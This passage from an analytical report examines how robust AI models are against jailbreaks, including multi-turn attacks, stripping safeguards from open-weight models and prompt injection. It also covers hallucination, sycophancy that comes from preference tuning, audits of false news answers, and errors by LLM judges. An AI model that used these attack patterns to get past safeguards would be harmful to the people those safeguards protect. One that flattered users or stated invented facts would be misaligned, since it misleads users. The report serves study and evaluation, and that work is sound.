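This is about a fortyfold increase, but it compares only two systems, so it does not establish a trend. Among systems released at about the same time, the institute found that some took specialists many hours to jailbreak, while basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on others. It mainly attributes the difference to how much each company had spent on building and testing defences, and to which products it chose to protect.

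Protection also depended heavily on the subject. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and the institute usually found it much easier to get harmful answers from the same model on other subjects. Models answered some forbidden requests without a jailbreak. Companies build some monitors for a single subject, and strict filters are harder to justify where harmful requests resemble legitimate ones.

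Open-weight models were the hardest to defend. Anyone who downloads one can switch off the filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair a weakness in the copies. The institute's experts defeated these models much faster than well-defended commercial ones. They defeated some weakly defended commercial systems about as quickly, so keeping a model private doesn't protect it much unless the company also invests in safeguards.

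The institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan. A straight-line fit had an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness in this sample. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will resist attacks better because it is more capable, and has to improve its defences separately.

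### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, measured how much an attacker gains by continuing after the first message. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attack attempts across 1,456 longer conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations.

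Part of any increase comes from having more chances. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 attempts each. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded at the single-prompt rate p, the success rate for a conversation would be 1 − (1 − p)^4.8. The last column of the table gives this figure, which is a rough guide because the two sets of prompts differed.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Expected from 4.8 independent tries |
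|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 62% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 86% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 87% |

For the two Claude models and Grok, repetition alone could explain almost all of the increase. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as repetition predicts, which suggests that something about longer conversations weakened it. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed far less often in conversations than on single prompts. Repetition can't lower a failure rate, so the model must have handled the two sets of attacks very differently. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would rank Nova 2 Lite close to Grok, although Nova 2 Lite had the lowest failure rate in conversations of all 15 models.

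Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. If each conversation counts once, the conversation rate for GPT-5.4 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The five-point gap between the two Claude models is therefore not good evidence that the newer one is weaker, but the jump from 2.7% to 24.7% is much too large to be due to chance.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast's conversation rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when Cisco's researchers turned on its reasoning mode. A company that turns off reasoning to save money could double its exposure to attacks without changing models, and the researchers found no public benchmark or developer's report that would have shown this risk.

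Successful attacks in these tests often produced content much milder than a bomb plan. On single prompts, models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results, because its researchers concluded that security has to come from outside the model and the company sells a product, AI Defense, that provides it. This is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, particularly to check the absolute rates. The general conclusion does not depend on Cisco, because GAO's investigators also failed with prewritten prompts and succeeded by continuing the conversation.

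### Passing only if every attempt fails

OpenAI's reports on its newest models use a stricter score. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and lets it adjust after reading each answer. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. With one attempt, this worst-case score equals the ordinary refusal rate. As n grows, the score can only stay the same or fall.

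How fast a model's worst-case score falls with repeated attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent, and the average rate is not enough to determine that. Suppose two models each resist 91.5% of attempts over a large set of harmful requests. In the first, every request has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through on each attempt. In the second, 8.5% of the requests always get through and the rest never do. With more attempts per request, the first model's worst-case score keeps falling, while the second's stays at 91.5%.

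| Attempts per request | Every request equally weak | Only some requests weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 41% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 1% | 91.5% |

Real models lie somewhere in between. Attempts resemble one another, so if one fails, a near copy will probably fail too. This helps the defender, because 50 attempts may be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones. But attackers also learn from refusals, so a later attempt can have a better chance than an earlier one. The chance-of-discovery formula used earlier for public releases assumes that the model's failure rate is fixed, but a skilled attacker tries to raise it.

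The developer of a finished product can also respond to attacks, by suspending accounts to cut short a run of attempts and by blocking a jailbreak for everyone once it notices one. Worst-case scores for a model alone leave out these responses, so they may overstate what an attacker could achieve against the product. But suspensions can come too late, and at least one came after GAO's investigators had finished.

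Which score to use depends on the harm. For insults, the average is more informative, because each one does limited damage. For help with a weapon, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough, and other people can reuse the jailbreak that produced it.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training methods for the model itself, whereas for GPT-5.6 it had mainly improved the surrounding filters.

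The comparison probably makes the new model look more robust than it is. Other AI models wrote the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks, which covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, specifically to defeat GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly. Prompts chosen because they beat one model will usually work less well against a different one, even if that model is no more robust overall.

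Two other parts of the testing make it likely that the improvement is real. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's habits directly. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several messages, which differed considerably from the attackers used in training. OpenAI ran all of these tests without its production filters, so an attacker would face more obstacles in the actual product.

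OpenAI reports an even higher score for resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At these average rates, if attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row and a 12% chance of resisting 1,000. GPT-5.6 Sol would have about a 2% chance of resisting 100. The improvement is large, but an attacker who can plant instructions on thousands of web pages needs only a few to work.

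Astra is also more dangerous when it fails. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A lower failure rate therefore does not guarantee less harm. If a successful jailbreak of Astra did five times as much damage as one of GPT-5.6 Sol, that would roughly cancel out the benefit of the drop in the failure rate from 41% to 8.5%.

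OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop harmless work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

### The case for delay

A safeguard can prevent harm even if skilled testers keep getting past it. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack, and 900 of them will give up after an hour. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat would stop those 900, while one that takes ten minutes would stop no one. A test that checks only whether a jailbreak exists would give both safeguards the same result.

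GAO's tests give this argument some support. The prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots, so a person who only copied such prompts would have got nothing. The argument has limits, because the investigators succeeded without exotic methods, but they were professionals whose job was to keep going. GAO acknowledges that the time required could vary with the topic and the user's experience. No one has published a test that gives novices the same task and counts how many give up.

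Evidence from actual attackers is thin and mixed. According to ABC News, authorities believe that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. ABC News does not explain why they failed. Safeguards may have stopped them, but missiles are hard to build even with help.

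Using effort to deter attackers also depends on keeping jailbreaks secret. The ten-minute jailbreak in the British tests was quick because someone had already published the weakness. Once a working method spreads, the 900 people who would have given up can simply copy it, and the safeguard is weak until the developer repairs it. OpenAI now retests its models against every jailbreak it has found and has a team on call around the clock to deal with new ones. How quickly a developer repairs a safeguard may therefore matter as much as how long the jailbreak took to find.

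The UK AI Security Institute argues more broadly that safeguards can delay attackers. Algorithms improve and computing gets more efficient, so a model with any given ability becomes cheaper to build each year. Eventually too many developers can build one for anybody to ensure that they all safeguard theirs. But if the first and most widely used models with a dangerous ability have strong safeguards, attackers must wait for an unprotected equivalent. During this interval, which researchers call an adaptation buffer, defenders can put the same ability to good use, change the rules or prepare for attacks.

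Astra is an example of how the interval could be used. OpenAI gave the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to more defenders. A company that repairs a flaw before attackers have a comparable model is safe from that flaw even if Astra's safeguards eventually fail.

### The objection from open-weight models

An attacker with a good enough open-weight model does not need a jailbreak. In April 2026, terrorism researchers told members of Congress that extremists were increasingly turning to models without safeguards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Even open models with their trained refusals intact may offer little resistance. In an earlier study of eight such models, Cisco's conversation attacks succeeded most often against Mistral Large-2,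 at a rate of 92.78%, SiliconANGLE reports.

The objection is strongest for the kind of help GAO's investigators obtained, which was plans for conventional attacks. Those plans were assembled from information that was already available, and a capable open model could probably do the same. Better safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude would inconvenience such an attacker and might lead to a warning to the police, but they would not withhold anything that is hard to find elsewhere.

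Safeguards on the best commercial models matter more for abilities that open models lack. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a smaller gap than two years earlier. If that still holds, safeguards on a leading model can keep a new ability from most attackers for roughly that long. This is enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to rebuild a country's defences against a biological attack.

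The move towards unprotected models is weak evidence that commercial safeguards have some effect, since attackers would have less reason to switch if ChatGPT gave them everything they wanted. But not all attackers have switched. Former members of Boko Haram described using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini alongside DeepSeek, perhaps because a polished product is easier to use than a model they would have to run themselves. Safeguards on the popular chatbots can make a difference for such users even when an open alternative exists.

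The value of the delay also depends on how governments treat open-weight models. Since June 2026, the White House has been developing a voluntary scheme to test advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials told companies that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Yet testing before release matters most for these models, because their developers cannot fix them afterwards.

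## How often do safety-tuned models state falsehoods?

A user can get a false statement from a chatbot with a single innocent question, whereas GAO's investigators had to persist to get attack plans. How often a chatbot states a falsehood, and what a developer can do about it, depends on the falsehood's source.

Language models sometimes invent falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Models also sometimes repeat false claims that people are already spreading. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot that explained why Ukraine had bombed the monastery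 would be repeating that claim. Models also sometimes write disinformation at a user's request, such as a fake news report about the shelling.

Refusal training can help when someone asks for disinformation, because the request may reveal the purpose. It does little to prevent invented or repeated falsehoods in answers to legitimate questions, such as those about birthdays and monasteries. Harm filters also do little, because they do not check whether a reply is true. A truth filter would have to distinguish valid statements from plausible errors, and Kalai and colleagues show that models invent facts where this distinction is hard to make.

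### Why models invent facts

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, count that as a vote for "valid", and otherwise count it as a vote for "error". The threshold is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

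error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than E. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does.

The factor of 2 arises because true statements and errors each make up half of the test, so mistakes on either kind count at half weight on the test but at full weight in the model's writing. If the model labels an error "valid", it must also write that error fairly often. If it labels a true statement "error", it writes that statement too rarely, and in a well-calibrated model the missing probability goes mostly to errors.

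A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls below it. The model therefore classifies every date as an error. This is incorrect only for the true date, but the true date makes up half the test, so the model gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model writes a date. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

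A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. Pretraining rewards matching the text, which pushes the calibration error δ towards zero and so makes errors hard to avoid. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable in any language model, because a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

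They also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses a method Alan Turing devised for working out how much a sample has missed. If many of the facts in a sample turned up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all. The full theorem subtracts corrections that, with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, lower the 20% to about 18%, before allowing for poor calibration.

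Other false statements arise partly because language models process text as tokens rather than single letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better models can eliminate these mistakes, but reasoning cannot recover an obscure birthday that was not in the training text.

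The theory explains less about falsehoods already in circulation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines truth only by the source text. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. Repeating a popular myth from the training text would not count as hallucination. The 2025 paper assumes error-free training text and notes that the many errors in real text should raise the error rate.

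### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Guessing then never scores worse on average than "I don't know", however low the model's confidence. If the model is 10% confident of an answer, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0.

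If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 − 0.9k points on average, which is negative when k is more than 1/9. For example, imagine two models that can each answer 60 of 100 test questions correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses and is right a tenth of the time, while the other says it doesn't know.

| | Guesses when unsure | Admits uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
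| Right answers | 64 | 60 |
| False answers | 36 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 64 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1/9 | 60 | 60 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 28 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes 36 false statements ranks above the one that makes none.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include a confidence threshold t and that each wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (At 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) The researchers want to change the main benchmarks because a new hallucination test would have little influence while the others kept rewarding guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench,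 gives partial credit, but under its rubric an honest "I don't know" may still score below an answer with some invented facts.

How much this incentive affects a given model depends on how closely the developer trains towards such tests. There is some evidence that post-training makes a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but reinforcement learning made the match worse. The same kind of training does reduce other falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This may be because raters recognise a familiar myth more easily than an invented date.

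### Agreement over truth

Preference tuning can also teach a model to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose a village library opened in 1923, but a user insists it opened in 1911. A rater who does not look up the date may prefer a reply that warmly agrees over one that corrects the user, and the reward model then learns to score agreement higher.

Even a mild preference among raters for agreeable replies can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time and the model starts with a 20% chance of giving it, that chance rises to about 65% under the preference-tuning formula with β at 0.2. Raters who check facts would reverse the effect, so the problem depends on whose approval the developer uses as a reward.

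In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This is some evidence that such rewards make models too agreeable, though OpenAI had changed several things at once. The false answers that participants got at DEF CON are also consistent with this explanation.

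The UK AI Security Institute has found that making models more persuasive can make them less accurate. A likely reason is that a model can be rewarded for changing someone's mind whether or not its supporting facts are true, and an invented statistic may convince a listener as well as a real one. The institute also reports that models are becoming more persuasive while more people use them to research political issues.

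### Error rates on factual questions

OpenAI tests factual accuracy on three sets of difficult prompts: prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and hard medical, legal and financial questions, where a mistake could have serious consequences. An automated grader with web access checks each reply for errors. OpenAI found that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol introduced in August 2026 had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

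Testing on conversations that earlier models got wrong should favour a new model, just as testing on jailbreaks that worked on older models does. But this can't be the main reason for Sol's improvement, because its error rate fell about as much on the sets that OpenAI had not built from flagged errors.

A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 16% or from 5% to 2%, so it does not show how many errors remain. OpenAI measures both the share of individual claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error, and the same improvement can look quite different on the two measures. The table assumes that each reply contains 20 claims and that errors are independent.

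| Share of claims that are wrong | Replies with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 4% (a 60% cut) | 56% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.8% (a 60% cut) | 15% |

If one claim in ten is wrong, cutting errors by 60% can still leave more than half of replies with a mistake. OpenAI's actual error rates, like its other scores on hard cases, do not represent average conversations.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

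Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that solved one version also solved the others.

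The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four runs was enough, so they could answer these questions but did not do so reliably.

Some of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. Passing a family takes at least eight, because each of the four variants must be answered correctly in more than one run. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get eight in a row right 78% of the time. The observed pass rate is higher, at 85.8%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. A business that sends a model the same kind of question thousands of times a day could therefore see either almost no errors or the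 same error again and again.

Models differed much more on the strict measure. Across all 18, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A buyer who compared only single-try scores would miss most of this variation.

These rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because every family started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. They are also weak evidence of how often models invent biographies or legal cases. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

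### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with claims it has already found to be false. For its August 2025 audit, it chose ten claims and wrote three prompts for each. Euronews (2025) describes these as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around safeguards. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that 35% of the 300 answers from ten chatbots repeated the false claim.

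Claude had the lowest rate of false answers, at 10%, followed by Gemini at 16.67%, according to The Decoder. Dataconomy puts Perplexity at 47% and Inflection's Pi at 57%. Each chatbot gave 30 answers, so Claude gave three false ones and Gemini gave five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pi gave 17, and the gap between it and Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 35% figure doesn't measure the risk to someone who asks an ordinary question about the news, because 100 of the 300 prompts were malicious. About 105 answers were false, and in principle nearly all of them could have come from the malicious prompts. Only ten of Pi's 30 prompts were malicious, so it must have repeated false claims at least seven times in response to neutral or leading questions. The same calculation can't show whether Claude or Gemini repeated any in response to such questions.

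NPR and NewsGuard's test in July 2026 is better evidence about ordinary users because it used no malicious prompts. They took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery.

NPR set a fairly strict standard, counting an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it, then added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.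 Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context, and that such questions are rare in normal use. The second objection is fair when estimating how common false answers are, but NPR was measuring what happens when a user does ask about propaganda.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a falsehood rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. The drop from 35% in an earlier audit is weak evidence of progress, since each audit uses only ten claims and some false claims are easier to debunk than others. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again for *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), but readers must register to download the results.

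### Answers about ordinary news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, extended earlier research by the BBC. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that, of more than 3,000 answers to 30 core questions, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind. These figures include answers that are true but poorly sourced, such as those that credit the wrong newspaper. Poor sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* gives the figure closest to a falsehood rate: 20% of answers had major accuracy problems,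 such as invented details or outdated information.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. But Gemini was among the best chatbots in NewsGuard's audit two months earlier. A chatbot can be good at rejecting known falsehoods and bad at attributing what it reports, so its result on one test doesn't predict its result on the other.

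The broadcasters found some improvement on the BBC's earlier results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, which would measure progress better than comparing unrelated studies. In June 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) described a separate audit of six chatbots on emerging news. Accuracy differed substantially between regions. It also fell sharply when prompts were imperfect, and people trying to find out what happened often get a detail of the question wrong.

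### Disinformation on request

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood may ask a chatbot to write it up as a news report. Refusal training covers such requests, but they are harder to classify than requests for bomb-making instructions, because persuasive essays, satire and short stories can all contain false claims for legitimate reasons. The model may also fail to detect that a claim is false, and so treat a request for propaganda as a request for an ordinary article.

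NewsGuard audited chatbots on false claims that favour China, using both innocent prompts and malicious ones that imitate users who want propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. These rates combine both kinds of prompt, so they do not measure how often a chatbot will write propaganda on request. They do suggest that protection depends on the language, as it does for other harmful requests. Such protection also does not stop a propagandist who uses an open-weight model.

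Propagandists can use a model even if it usually refuses, since they can discard the refusals and publish the rest. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, a pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda Network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, many of them written by AI, to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Models are most reliable on facts that appear often in their training text, and repeating a falsehood this often can make it look like one of those facts. Chatbots can also find the articles through web search.

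### Answering more or erring less

NewsGuard's audits from 2024 and 2025 show how much a chatbot's error rate depends on how often it refuses to answer. A NewsGuard press release (2025) also gives a broader failure rate that counts both refusals and falsehoods. The share of false claims that chatbots debunked can be calculated from this rate.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
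| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Over the year, chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%.

Whether the 2024 or 2025 chatbots served users better depends on how much harm a repeated falsehood does. If a chatbot gains one point for each debunk, gains nothing for declining and loses k points for each repeated falsehood, then for every 100 prompts the 2024 chatbots score 51 − 18k and the 2025 chatbots score 65 − 35k. These scores are equal when k is about 0.8. If a repeated falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good, k is 1 and the more cautious 2024 chatbots score higher. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different claims.

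Web search is one reason for the change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline less often, and that both changes made them more useful for some questions but led them to spread more misinformation on others. A model needs search to learn about events after its training, but the search can return correct reports, false ones or both. Perplexity, a search-based service, debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half.

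NPR's results from 2026 suggest that web search does not necessarily make chatbots' answers worse. The six chatbots it tested all had web access, and they left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the claims, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. Answering fewer questions therefore does not make a system accurate on those it still answers, although Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries.

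Source quality probably explains part of the difference between good and bad answers. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This makes chatbots most likely to fail in the first hours after a story breaks, or in languages with few independent newspapers.

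Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data. But chatbots may not use a correction even after it is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it wrote about those images and claims.

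Links to sources let users check an answer, but researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the pages cited, according to NPR. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and says the second answer is usually better.

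## How far can the measured rates be trusted?

Testers can rarely read every answer in a large test, so they mostly rely on language models to judge whether each answer is harmful or false. When failures are rare, even a judge that is nearly always right can produce a badly wrong failure rate.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless answers. Its correct flags make up 0.9% of all answers and its false alarms 1.98%, so the measured rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true one. The same judge would understate a high rate. If half the answers were harmful, the measured rate would be 46%. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 17% of answers are harmful.

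Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the measured rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failure rates, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 1%.

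The correction's accuracy depends on the two error rates, which testers estimate by having people label some of the answers. If they estimate the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected figure falls from 1% to 0.43%, and at 3% it becomes negative. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, they would need about 3,000 labelled harmless answers. The catch rate matters much less here, since estimating it at 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected figure only from 1% to 1.13%. For a rare harm, testers therefore learn most from labelling answers that turn out to be harmless.

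Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model than on another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when testers estimate a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for a second. On biology exam questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 than for Gemma 3, and a comparison that reused error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high statistical confidence.

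The same could happen in a safety test. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 1% of the time, but the second discusses dangers at greater length, which triggers false alarms on 3% of its harmless answers, compared with 2% for the first. The second model's measured rate is 3.87%. Correcting it with the first model's error rates gives 2.1%, so the second model looks about twice as harmful as the first.

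Real judges can be much worse than the one in these examples. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. The people found about 270 of the answers (45%) harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Flags that were correct | Failure rate it would report |
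|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The same answers could therefore produce a failure rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. The last three judges were small general-purpose models given a short instruction that Gao had not tuned, so larger judges may do far better. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking for its deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe their judging procedures as validated but possibly imperfect.

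Attacks make answers harder to judge, because they can produce text unlike the answers the judge was trained on. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected answers that four open-weight models gave under attack, kept those that a first judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22% by the paper's counts, although its printed percentages are swapped. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this set, did little better than chance.

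The set leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right, so this does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong. But adding more judges did not solve the problem, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when it makes many attempts. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2%, then with 50 attempts per request, the judge will flag at least one answer for 64% of the requests. Schwinn and colleagues found that, in one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate but came last after they corrected for false alarms.

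### Sample size and chance

The earlier limit of about 3 failures in 1,000 conversations follows from a general rule for tests that find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n answers in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Such a test therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate as low as OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 would require about 35,000 answers without a failure.

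The rule assumes independent answers and a perfect judge. If 1,000 clean answers came from asking 100 prompts ten times each, and the model always responded to a given prompt the same way, the test would amount to 100 trials and the limit would rise to 3%. If the answers were independent but the judge detected only 17% of harmful ones, as Qwen2.5-7B did in Gao's test, the limit would be about 1.7%.

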